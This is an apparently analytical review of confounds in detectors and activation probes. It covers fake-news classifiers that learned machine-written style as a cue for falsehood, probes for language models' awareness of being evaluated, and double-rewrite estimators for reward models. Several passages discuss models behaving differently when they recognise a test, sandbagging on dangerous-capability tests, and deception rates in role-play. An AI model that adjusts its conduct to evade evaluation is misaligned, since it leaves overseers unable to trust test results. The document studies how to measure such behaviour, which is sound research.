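A detector trained only on human-written text classified ChatGPT paraphrases of real news nearly as accurately as the originals. When machine-written text replaced a third of the fake stories in its training data, its accuracy on the paraphrases fell by 58 points. Across all ten detectors, replacing half of the fakes lowered accuracy on paraphrased real news by 25 to 60 points. It also widened the average accuracy gap between human-written and machine-written fakes from 6 points to 35, mainly by raising accuracy on the machine-written ones from 75% to 99%. That rise could partly reflect better detection of ChatGPT's false stories, but the drop on its paraphrases of true ones is clear evidence that the detectors used machine-written style as a sign of fake news.

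A dataset of human-written real news and machine-written fake news has the same one-sided design as the two-coordinate example. A detector trained on it was 98.7% accurate on those two groups but called 88% of human-written fakes real. Training on machine-paraphrased real news and human-written fakes reversed the cue, so that machine style went with real news. This second detector was 93.5% accurate on its own two groups but called 71% of human-written real news fake and 96% of machine-written fakes real.

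Even the fully one-sided detectors didn't rely on authorship alone. Su, Cardie and Nakov point out that a pure authorship detector that flags 99.8% of machine-written fake news should also flag 99.8% of machine-written real news. The actual detector left about 20% of that real news unflagged. The other signal it used could be a sign of truth, or a difference between paraphrasing an article and inventing one.

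### What the detectors could have picked up

Su and colleagues looked for available cues by measuring features of the GossipCop++ articles with a toolkit for analysing news. The features included punctuation, parts of speech, word length, readability and emotional language. Most differed significantly between machine-written fake news and human-written news, whether real or fake. Far fewer differed significantly between real and fake news written by humans. A classifier therefore had more cues for detecting ChatGPT's writing than for detecting falsehood.

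The feature table is better evidence that these differences exist than of their direction. In the table, the machine-written fakes are longer than human-written news, but Su, Cardie and Nakov found that machine-written articles in the same dataset were shorter on average.

Su and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the features. It correctly classified 77% of human-written real news, 47% of human-written fakes and 96% of machine-written fakes. They then removed every feature that differed significantly between the two kinds of fake. Accuracy rose to 54% on human fakes and fell to 87% on machine fakes, which narrowed the gap from 48 points to 33. Features that don't differ significantly on their own may still reveal authorship in combination. Accuracy on real news also fell by nearly 6 points, presumably because some of the removed features helped to identify it.

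### Adding paraphrased real news to the training data

Su and colleagues' main remedy was to put paraphrased real news into the training set. They describe it as inspired by adversarial training, but it amounts to filling the empty cell in the dataset. The large detectors changed as follows on GossipCop++:

| Detector | Human fake, before → after | Paraphrased real, before → after |
|---|---|---|
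| RoBERTa | 78.0% → 84.5% | 24.2% → 90.7% |
| BERT | 70.1% → 77.9% | 52.6% → 89.5% |
| ELECTRA | 71.7% → 77.6% | 32.0% → 90.8% |
| ALBERT | 56.4% → 62.4% | 58.0% → 93.5% |
| DeBERTa | 67.6% → 77.4% | 38.4% → 94.1% |

On PolitiFact++, accuracy on paraphrased real news rose to 88–97%, and accuracy on human-written fakes improved for nine of the ten detectors.

This looks like an improvement throughout only because the before-and-after comparison leaves out human-written real news, on which the detectors got worse. The follow-up allows an estimate of that decline. When paraphrases replaced half of the real training articles, with the fakes still half human and half machine, the ten detectors lost 7 to 14 points on human-written real news, 10 on average. They gained 8 points on average on human-written fakes. Overall, the detectors had become more likely to label any human-written article fake,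 and slightly worse at telling true from false in human-written text.

The make-up of the training data explains why. Before the change, two thirds of the human-written training articles were real, so a detector that could recognise human authorship would be right more often if it leaned towards "real" for those articles. Afterwards, only half were real, so human authorship no longer favoured either label. Part of the apparent improvement on human-written fakes therefore came from losing the bias towards labelling human text "real".

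The same change lowered accuracy more on unfamiliar news. On the human-written real news in PolitiFact++, accuracy fell by 6 to 34 points, about 20 on average. The dataset has only 194 such articles, and they are roughly ten times as long as its human-written fake ones, so the exact size of the drop may not generalize to other datasets.

Su, Cardie and Nakov recommended training detectors for familiar kinds of news on human-written articles, both real and fake. They recommended adding machine-written text when the detector has to work in new domains, because the mixture narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar news for most groups of articles.

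### Did the detectors stop using authorship?

The follow-up's figures imply that, on a test set where half of the human articles and half of the machine articles are fake, RoBERTa-large would have called 90% of the machine articles and 47% of the human ones fake before the real class included paraphrases. Afterwards, it would have called 56% of the machine articles and 59% of the human ones fake, so machine authorship no longer made a "fake" verdict more likely.

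The detector had not necessarily lost the information. Its average accuracy after the change was 93% on machine text and 75% on human text, so the two were far from interchangeable. One likely reason is that ChatGPT invented the fakes from a title and a description but paraphrased real news from whole articles. Su, Cardie and Nakov found that the two kinds of machine text had visibly different length distributions, while human-written fake and real news had similar ones. A detector could do well on machine text by distinguishing invention from paraphrase, and recognizing text as ChatGPT's would help determine when to apply that rule.

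After the remedy, authorship alone no longer predicted whether an article was fake, but the training didn't require the detector to stop representing authorship. Freezing the repaired detector and training a second classifier to predict authorship from its activations would test directly whether it still did, but neither study tried this. A better dataset would also have included paraphrases of the human-written fakes, so that both classes contained the same kind of machine text.

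### Later studies with paraphrases on both sides

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, paraphrased both the real and the fake items in a collection of 5,524 real and 5,030 fake items about COVID-19. They used GPT, Llama and Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model. All 17 of their detectors were less accurate on the paraphrases than on human text. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% on human text to 92.2% on GPT's paraphrases, 90.2% on Llama's and 87.7% on Pegasus's. The accuracy of a detector built on Llama fell from 93.9% to 91.8%, 92.7% and 87.9%, in the same order. Das and Dodge conclude that paraphrasing makes fake news harder to detect, which seems to contradict the 2023 finding.

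The two results are compatible. Das and Dodge had no dataset in which machine text appeared only among the fakes, so the data would not have taught their detectors to associate machine text with fake news. They don't report accuracy separately for real and fake items, but the overall accuracy makes a strong bias towards calling machine text fake unlikely. Even if all of BERT's errors on GPT's paraphrases were real items labelled fake, it would still have classified about 85% of the real items correctly, assuming the test set had the same balance of real and fake items as the whole collection. Their second dataset, of short political statements with six grades of truth, can't show whether there was such a bias, because no detector got more than 28% right even on the original text.

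They also found that a rewrite meant to be neutral can change a text's sentiment. In one example, Llama turned a negative sentence about a hoax into helpful advice on avoiding misinformation, and BERT's classification changed from fake to real. About 7% of GPT's paraphrases on COVID-19 shifted by more than half a point on Das and Dodge's sentiment scale, which runs from −2 to 2, and many of these still scored high on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. So a high similarity score, like the 0.95 for the paraphrased real news in 2023, doesn't guarantee that a rewrite preserved everything relevant.

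Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, used only the machine-written text in GossipCop++, which comprised 4,084 fakes and 4,169 paraphrases of real articles. BERT reached 87.5% accuracy and RoBERTa 89.7%, though neither could use differences between human and machine authorship. Their own detector reached 93.7%, and between 91.6% and 94.8% on versions written by GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA2-7B. It instructs a language model to produce fake news and measures the probability the model assigns to each word of an existing article under that instruction. Words in the fakes tended to get higher probabilities than words in the real articles.

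Wang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to a fingerprint that malicious prompts leave in a text. If they are right, putting both classes through a language model removes one stylistic cue but leaves another, because the instructions for the two classes differed. Another possible explanation is that invented details are more predictable than details carried over from real reporting. The dataset can't distinguish between these explanations.

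None of these studies repeats the original four-group test with current models. The nearest recent evidence on legitimate machine-written news comes from human readers. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly judged the truth of 75.1% of AI-written fakes but only 65.8% of AI-written legitimate items. The detectors erred in the same direction, although a general readiness to doubt the news would also produce this pattern. The readers can't simply have been penalising text they recognised as machine-written, since they correctly identified the origin of the legitimate items only 44.6% of the time.

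*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of disaster messages, treats who wrote a message and whether it is true as separate questions. A disaster victim may use a language model to translate a genuine call for help, and a filter that rejects machine-written text would block it.

### From fine-tuned detectors to linear probes

The arrangement of the training data has the same effect on a probe. In the two-coordinate example, let falsehood be the concept and ChatGPT's style the rewrite coordinate. Human real news is at (0,0), human fakes at (1,0) and machine fakes at (1,3). With equal numbers of the two kinds of fake, the mean-difference direction is (1,1.5) and the halfway threshold is 1.625. The probe classifies a paraphrased real article at (0,3) as fake, with a score of 4.5, and a human-written fake as real, with a score of 1. The fine-tuned detectors did worst on these two groups. If paraphrases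 make up half of the real class, the direction becomes (1,0) and both errors disappear.

The logistic regression on news features is the detector in these studies most like a linear probe, because it also learns weights for features that stay fixed during training. It showed the same gap between human-written and machine-written fake news, so the gap doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to linear probes, though. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so a detector can strengthen a weak trace of authorship, suppress it, or build separate rules for human and machine text. A linear probe on frozen activations can only use what the model already computes, and it applies one direction to every text. If a model represents falsehood differently in human and machine text, that direction has to be a compromise between the two, and the probe might lose more or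 less on human text than the 10 points these detectors lost.

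## Rewritten prompts in tests of evaluation-awareness probes

Adding paraphrased real news to the training data removed much of the fake-news detectors' bias. The same fix can create a new confound if researchers fill an empty cell with rewritten text but don't rewrite the text in the other cells. This may have happened in a study of probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

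*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's ability to recognise tests matters for safety. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in deployment, or deliberately do badly when the test measures dangerous skills. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would not have been reliable.

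### Why researchers suspect format

Asking a model whether it is being tested can itself suggest a test, so Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead. They trained their best all-round probe on pairs of prompts that contained the question of whether the model was undergoing an evaluation and differed only in the answer letter, which stood for yes or no. On 400 unfamiliar prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment", the probe had an AUC of 0.816. Using only prompt length gave an AUC of 0.584, and using only the number of special characters gave 0.598, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe wasn't just relying on spurious cues.

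Those two baselines were too weak to rule out format as an explanation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts and got an AUC of 0.993. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so "choice" and "choices" indicate a testing prompt, while "write" and "message" indicate a deployment prompt. The classifier was trained on labels from this collection and the probe was not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But any direction that responds to multiple-choice layout will do well on these prompts, even if it is unrelated to being tested.

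Nguyen and colleagues also found on inspection that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe misclassified real users' maths questions when they resembled benchmark items.

Format also appears in models' explanations of their own judgements. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and give their reasons. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% from the largest models, which had around 12 billion. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and these models are far smaller than current leading systems. Still, format is a cue that a probe could use.

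### Four kinds of prompt

Devbunova tested this by crossing context with format:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | ShareGPT prompts that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening turns from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue | Opening prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

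The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT prompts had a median of 113. Devbunova therefore sampled ShareGPT prompts to match the benchmark questions' length distribution, which left 1,076 of each. A routing step sorted the ShareGPT prompts by the reasoning they required, and DeepSeek rewrote those that suited a benchmark template. For an MMLU-style question, it had to write exactly four answer options.

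The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from real benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT prompts, the usual contrast in such studies. The paired probe learned from all four cells. At layer 24, they classified these percentages of each group as evaluation:

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
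|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual turns | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT prompts | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Results at the other layers were similar. Devbunova concludes that the standard probe detects benchmark format and that the paired probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label.

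The evidence for the first conclusion is good. Devbunova also had DeepSeek rewrite ShareGPT prompts in a formal tone without benchmark structure, and the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. DeepSeek's general style therefore can't easily explain the 94.5% result with the multiple-choice template.

Devbunova labels a prompt by its origin, but a user's question with four invented answer options has arguably become a test question. If so, the standard probe was right about many of the prompts counted as errors, and the rewrite changed the concept as well as the format.

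### Answers that leaked into the rewrites

DeepSeek sometimes added things that didn't belong in the prompts, such as a filled-in "Answer:" field or the outline of a solution. Devbunova calls this answer leakage and removed it before the main tests. The cleanup had a large effect on the standard probe:

| Rewritten ShareGPT prompts | Classified as evaluation before cleanup | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|
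| Benchmark format | 55–70% | 94–95% |
| Benchmark format and formal tone | 51–68% | 88–91% |

The leaked answers had partly hidden the effect of format, possibly because the probe used only the last token. A benchmark question normally ends with its last option or the question itself, so a prompt that ends with an answer would give the probe an unfamiliar final token. Devbunova didn't test this explanation.

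The published instructions for DeepSeek's rewrites prohibit indicating the correct option or including a solution. If the instructions included these rules from the start, DeepSeek's rewrites violated them often enough to shift the result by 25 to 40 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to inspect the rewrites, however carefully they word the instructions.

Leaked answers would have been even more damaging in the paired probe's training data. Only the rewritten prompts could contain them, and all of those prompts were labeled "deployment", so an answer field would have revealed the label. The cleanup removed that cue, but a search for answer fields can't remove DeepSeek's word choice or the way it builds questions.

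### Context or DeepSeek's style?

Devbunova's prompts fall into four cells, evaluation and deployment prompts in benchmark and casual formats. Format no longer predicts the label by itself, but within each format the source still predicts it perfectly. DeepSeek rewrote all the deployment prompts in benchmark format and none of the other prompts. Among the casual prompts, every evaluation prompt came from MuTual and every deployment prompt from ShareGPT. Devbunova doesn't raise this problem, but it follows from how the cells were filled.

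A probe could therefore get every label right without detecting context at all. Let f be 1 for benchmark format, d be 1 for DeepSeek's style and m be 1 for whatever distinguishes MuTual, with each 0 otherwise. Take the rule f − d + m, and let a score above 0.5 mean "evaluation":

| Prompts | f | d | m | Score | Rule's verdict | Actual context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Evaluation | Evaluation |
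| MuTual turns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| ShareGPT prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Deployment | Deployment |
| ShareGPT, rewritten as benchmark questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Deployment | Deployment |
| ShareGPT, rewritten in a formal tone | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Deployment | Deployment |
| Benchmark questions, rewritten by DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Deployment | Evaluation |

The rule is linear, so logistic regression could learn it. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a held-out fifth of the pooled data, which came from the same four sources, so the test couldn't show whether the probe had learned this rule or one based on context. A linear probe could also detect DeepSeek's style fairly easily, since Quaremba and colleagues identified machine text with last-token probes on a closely related model.

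The formal-tone rewrites don't settle the question. Devbunova reports results on them only for the standard probe, which never trained on DeepSeek's text and so couldn't learn its style as a cue. Running the paired probe on them wouldn't help either, because both rules predict "deployment". All the DeepSeek text in the study started out as ShareGPT prompts.

Length is another possible shortcut. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ShareGPT prompts, but the rewritten prompts were slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter, so deployment prompts tended to be longer than evaluation prompts in both formats. The difference in benchmark format was probably too small to explain the paired probe's accuracy, but it could have contributed to it.

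One of Devbunova's side experiments gives some evidence that the probes don't track a general sense of context. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. These prompts are harmful requests written to test models, so one might expect a probe for evaluation context to flag at least some of them. The source-based rule scores them 0 because they have neither benchmark format nor MuTual's style.

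The paired probe classified 100% of the opening turns from MuTual dialogues as evaluation, although these turns contain little sign of a test when cut off from the rest of their test items. Harmful requests on their own may also look like something a real user would type, yet the probe did not classify them the same way. It would produce both results if it recognised MuTual as a source.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, take Devbunova's result as evidence of a genuine context signal. They also had open models classify 5,733 prompts from the same four cells. The best model's AUC was only 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, or about chance. Models can hold information they don't report, so this doesn't contradict the paired probe's near-perfect accuracy. However, a probe that recognised the four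 sources would produce the same gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own answers.

### The missing control

The obvious control, shown in the last row of the table above, is to have DeepSeek rewrite real MMLU, ARC and GSM8K items into the same templates, then run the existing paired probe on them without retraining. These prompts would combine an evaluation origin, benchmark format and DeepSeek's style, which no prompts in the training data do.

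| Rewritten benchmark items classified as evaluation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 98%, like the originals | DeepSeek's style had little effect, and the probe uses context or some other property that survives rewriting |
| About 7%, like the rewritten ShareGPT prompts | The probe uses DeepSeek's style to recognise deployment prompts in benchmark format |
| Somewhere in between | The probe uses both, or DeepSeek left a weaker mark on some items |

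Even a result of 98% wouldn't prove that the probe detects context. Benchmark questions cover school subjects and ShareGPT prompts cover whatever users wanted help with, and rewriting preserves that difference in topic. Harmless homework questions from real users, rewritten in the same way, would help separate topic from context.

The control also needs DeepSeek to edit both sets of prompts by roughly the same amount. A benchmark question already fits the template, so DeepSeek might return it almost unchanged, and the probe would then classify it as evaluation because it had so little of DeepSeek's style. For multiple-choice items, the researcher could first delete the answer options so that DeepSeek had to write new ones, as it did for the ShareGPT prompts. Comparing edit distances between the two sets would show whether this had worked.

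If the probe failed the control, adding the rewritten benchmark items to its training data would be a sensible fix, though differences between the two sides can remain even when the same model rewrites both. The casual half of the dataset would need its own fix, such as conversational test prompts from several sources, because rewriting benchmark questions does not separate context from MuTual.

### Rewriting tests to look like real use

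In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues used a rewriter to change how models behave. They started with 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each that were meant to look more like real use. Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored how much each version looked like deployment, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, or the original if none scored higher.

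The average probe score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, where a higher score means more like deployment. The share of prompts above the threshold for deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so nearly three quarters still looked like tests to the probe. The change in behaviour was larger. A judging model classified each response as honest, deceptive or a refusal, and the shares changed by these amounts in percentage points:

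| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

The abstract gives Claude's 29-point fall in deception as the largest, but the results by model show larger falls for Llama and Gemini. On average, honest responses and refusals each rose by about 13 points, and deceptive responses fell by about 25. Xiong and colleagues attribute these changes to evaluation awareness, arguing that models behave differently when a prompt no longer looks like a test.

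But the rewrites also changed the task. The originals told the model to play a character, while the rewriting instructions asked for a first-person account that ended with the narrator asking what to say. In one example, the original cast the model as an employee who had missed a deadline, and Claude answered the manager with an excuse about technical problems. In the rewrite, an employee asked for advice on what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended taking responsibility. The judge recorded a switch from deceptive to honest. But playing a liar in a role-play is a different task from advising a real person to lie, and a model might respond differently to the two for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness.

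The probe's threshold is also a poor guide to the change in behaviour. Because the researchers never accepted a lower score, prompts could cross the threshold only towards deployment, and about 43 of the 371 did. Llama gave 145 fewer deceptive responses, so at least 100 of those changes must have come from prompts that stayed on the same side of the threshold.

Xiong and colleagues offer some evidence for their explanation. In the larger models, bigger increases in probe score were correlated with more switches from deception to honesty or refusal. But more thorough rewriting could produce the same correlation by both raising the probe score and turning a role-play more completely into a request for advice.

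Their control randomly altered sentences in the prompts, and 15.1% of the altered prompts scored above the threshold, about the same as the originals. This shows that random damage doesn't make prompts look like deployment, but the control didn't test ordinary rewrites by Claude, and the probe didn't select among the altered prompts. Selection alone raises scores, because if the scores of seven rewrites vary randomly around the original's with standard deviation σ, the highest will be about 1.35σ above it on average, even if rewriting has no overall effect.

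Three additional sets of prompts would help to separate these effects:

- **Neutral rewrites, chosen at random.** Claude rewords each scenario but keeps the role-play, the layout and the signs of a test. Any change in behaviour is then due to Claude's wording or to small unintended changes.
- **Neutral rewrites, chosen by the probe.** Claude writes seven neutral versions and the probe selects one, which adds the effect of selection.
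- **Realistic role-plays.** Claude removes the signs of a test but still asks the model to answer as the character. Comparing these with neutral rewrites chosen in the same way isolates realism from the switch to giving advice.

If neutral rewrites reduced deception by nearly 25 points, there would be little left for evaluation awareness to explain. Xiong and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger if only the realistic role-plays had an effect.

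One experiment gives some reason to expect neutral rewrites to matter. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from the collection that Nguyen and colleagues used for testing, taking the best of three neutral paraphrases for each prompt. Accuracy at telling tests from deployment fell by 5 points on average, a statistically significant drop for 13 of 36 models. The paraphrases also shifted different models in opposite directions. The experiment measured classification, not honesty, so it doesn't show how much of Xiong and colleagues' effect would remain.

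Singh and Chaudhary's intervention has a similar gap. They had a language model edit 200 prompts that had looked strongly like tests, replacing words associated with evaluation. On average, 48% of the prompts switched to "deployment", and 71% did when they also steered activations. They tested editing, steering and both together, but not a neutral edit. Some of the switches could therefore be due to rewording in general, especially since they had picked prompts with extreme scores, which tend to become less extreme after any change.

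### Closely matched pairs instead of rewrites

Researchers can avoid a rewriter's style by changing only a few words in each prompt. Heidari and colleagues built their probes from 16 matched pairs of prompts used in earlier work. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one has a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The shared task text cancels out in the mean difference.

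They tested the resulting directions on real user prompts and questions from the honesty benchmark MASK. In all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters), the AUC at the best layer was above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Since the probes were never trained on rewritten text, they couldn't have learned a rewriter's style as a substitute for the label.

But the test prompts still differed in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the matched training pairs make it unlikely that the probe direction mostly reflects such features. Noël's results weaken this argument. Noël took pairs that differed only in the answer letter, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, and randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as positive. The resulting directions carried no consistent information about evaluation, yet on the 400 testing and deployment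 prompts they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as the best layer's distance from an AUC of 0.5. So matching the training pairs can't make up for a test set in which the testing and deployment prompts differ in format.

Heidari and colleagues' results for Nemotron-49B show another problem. When they averaged the probe score over all tokens, the middle and later layers separated the two kinds of prompt in the wrong direction, with an AUC of about 0.3. A threshold set on two other benchmarks therefore misclassified most of the MASK test. The activations distinguished the two groups, but which group scored as more evaluation-like depended on the benchmark.

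The wording of a matched pair can also be a confound. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of describing deployment, combined them into 36 contrasts, and put the same task text in each. Directions built from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.375 for directions built from different contrasts. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the contrasts, 40% was specific to the evaluation wording, and 32% was specific to the deployment wording.

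The choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion. Noël paired one description of an evaluation with different descriptions of deployment, and the correlation between a model's size and its probe score was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on the pairing. Those figures come from only four Qwen2.5 models, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

Varying the wording would help, but adding examples with the same wording wouldn't help much, because a single task was enough to recover a contrast's direction almost exactly. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine contrasts, even if the models differ as much as published results suggest. So for Heidari and colleagues' probes, the number of different phrasings among the 16 pairs matters more than the number of pairs.

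Matched pairs could also help resolve the doubt about Devbunova's paired probe. Researchers could average a direction over many phrasings, with no DeepSeek text in the training data, and use it to score both the original benchmark questions and DeepSeek's rewrites. If the scores were similar but the paired probe classified the rewrites as deployment, the likely cause would be that the paired probe was trained on a single rewritten cell.

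## Rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's changes

Matched pairs work when a short phrase can express the concept. Sentiment and helpfulness run through a whole text, so changing them requires rewriting the text, and the rewriter makes other changes too. The most developed solution, rewriting twice, comes from research on reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. Reber and colleagues developed it for RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method for measuring how strongly a reward model responds to one attribute of an answer, such as its length.

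### Three estimates of an attribute's effect

Let W be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be the score. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of the same answer that differ only in the attribute, and E is the average over all answers. The data contain only one version of each answer, so researchers have to approximate the other. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of answer y that sets the attribute to w. There are then three ways to estimate the effect:

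| Estimate | Answers that have the attribute | Answers that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Average of R(y) | Subtract average of R(y) |
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y,0)) | R(Re(y,1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y,0),1)) − R(Re(y,0)) | R(Re(y,1)) − R(Re(Re(y,1),0)) |

Both rewriting methods average their differences over every answer, so each group counts in proportion to its size.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the need for a second rewrite with misspelled film reviews. They tested whether starting a review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. Asked to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite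 restored "It was great" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6.

The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would imply that vowels lower the reward model's score. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because it compares two texts with correct spelling.

### Why the errors cancel

The proof gives symbols to the three groups of attributes from the first section: W is the target, Z stays fixed in every rewrite, and ξ may change unasked, as spelling does. It then makes two assumptions:

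- **Same side changes.** After a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whether the instruction was to add the target attribute or remove it.
- **No interaction.** The score is a sum, R = g(W,Z) + e(ξ), so spelling is worth the same in a positive review as in a negative one.

Take an answer that has the attribute. Its first rewrite scores g(0,Z) + e(ξ′) and its second scores g(1,Z) + e(ξ″). The difference is

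g(1,Z) − g(0,Z) + e(ξ″) − e(ξ′)

Since ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average and leave the effect of the attribute. With a single rewrite, the leftover term is e(ξ) − e(ξ′), which need not average to zero because ξ comes from the original author and ξ′ from the rewriter.

The proof also requires that text rewritten twice has, on average, the same unintended changes as text rewritten once. This is true of spelling, since corrected spelling stays corrected, but the effects of the rewriter's other habits may build up with each pass. Reber and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient and present the theorem as evidence that the approach can work, not that it always will.

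### Tests with known answers

In the vowel test, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the planted typos became more frequent. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout.

The second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output shouldn't depend on a review's length. Reber and colleagues made 11 versions of a collection of about 9,100 film reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate gradually fell while the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

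The paper doesn't explain the drift, but it would occur if GPT-4o made a review's sentiment slightly clearer with each edit. Shortening a long positive review would then raise its score, and lengthening a short negative review would lower its score, so the longer version would score lower in both cases.

A third test used 5,148 answers with human ratings for helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness was unknown, but it shouldn't depend on how strongly helpfulness and complexity are correlated in the sample. The naive estimate rose with that correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

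All three tests plant a correlation in the original texts, but none plants a side change that depends on the direction of the rewrite. They therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the assumption that side changes are the same in both directions fails.

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One model was built partly to correct that preference, and RATE showed a smaller improvement over its predecessor than the naive method did. There is no known answer to check these results against, so they show that the choice of method matters but are weaker evidence of which estimates are right. The second rewrite adds little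 expense, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

### From scores to activations

Nothing in the cancellation argument requires R to be a reward. What follows is a derivation that extends it to activations, a step Reber and colleagues don't take. Replace the score R(y) with h(y), the activation vector for text y at some layer, and average over all n texts:

v = (1/n) × { sum over positives of [h(Re(Re(y,0),1)) − h(Re(y,0))] + sum over negatives of [h(Re(y,1)) − h(Re(Re(y,1),0))] }

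This is a mean-difference direction computed only from rewritten texts. Each coordinate of h is a number computed from the text, like a score, so the proof applies to each coordinate separately. In the two-coordinate example, a human negative at (0,0) becomes a rewritten positive at (1,3) and then a double-rewritten negative at (0,3). Subtracting the double-rewritten negative from the rewritten positive gives (1,0), which contains only the concept.

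A probe trained on the same rewrites avoids the shortcut as long as the rewriter's changes, ξ, have the same distribution on both sides, because a classifier then can't predict the label from ξ. The probe needs no other assumption to avoid it.

The guarantee doesn't cover every method of computing a steering vector. Averaging works because unwanted changes in opposite directions cancel, but the principal component used in Representation Engineering depends on squared differences, which can't cancel. If a rewriter sometimes adds a list and sometimes removes one, the average difference may not represent lists at all, while the first principal component represents mostly lists. *VoirDire* (2026) encounters this problem when it uses pairs of rewrites to find irrelevant features that sway language models acting as judges. Its error bound includes squared terms for unintended changes, and it concludes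 that a few bad rewrites are tolerable if their effect is small relative to the intended change.

### Instructions that bring different side edits

The assumption most likely to fail is that both rewrites make the same side changes. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite news, novels, Reddit posts and television synopses, and measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length with fixed formulas. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to make a text harder to read without mentioning formality, it also made the text more formal. It was less accurate at following instructions that went against this association, such as "harder to read but less formal".

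Chang and colleagues measured how far each rewrite moved at right angles to the requested change. In the model with the smallest side effects, this sideways movement was typically 72% as long as the whole movement. A smaller model still had severe side effects when told not to change anything else. Reber and colleagues used the same kind of instruction, so they can't rely on it to enforce their assumption.

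Fine-tuning may not solve this problem. After Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow such requests more exactly, its side effects were almost equally large for requests that fitted the association and requests that opposed it, but mostly because they had grown for the requests that fitted.

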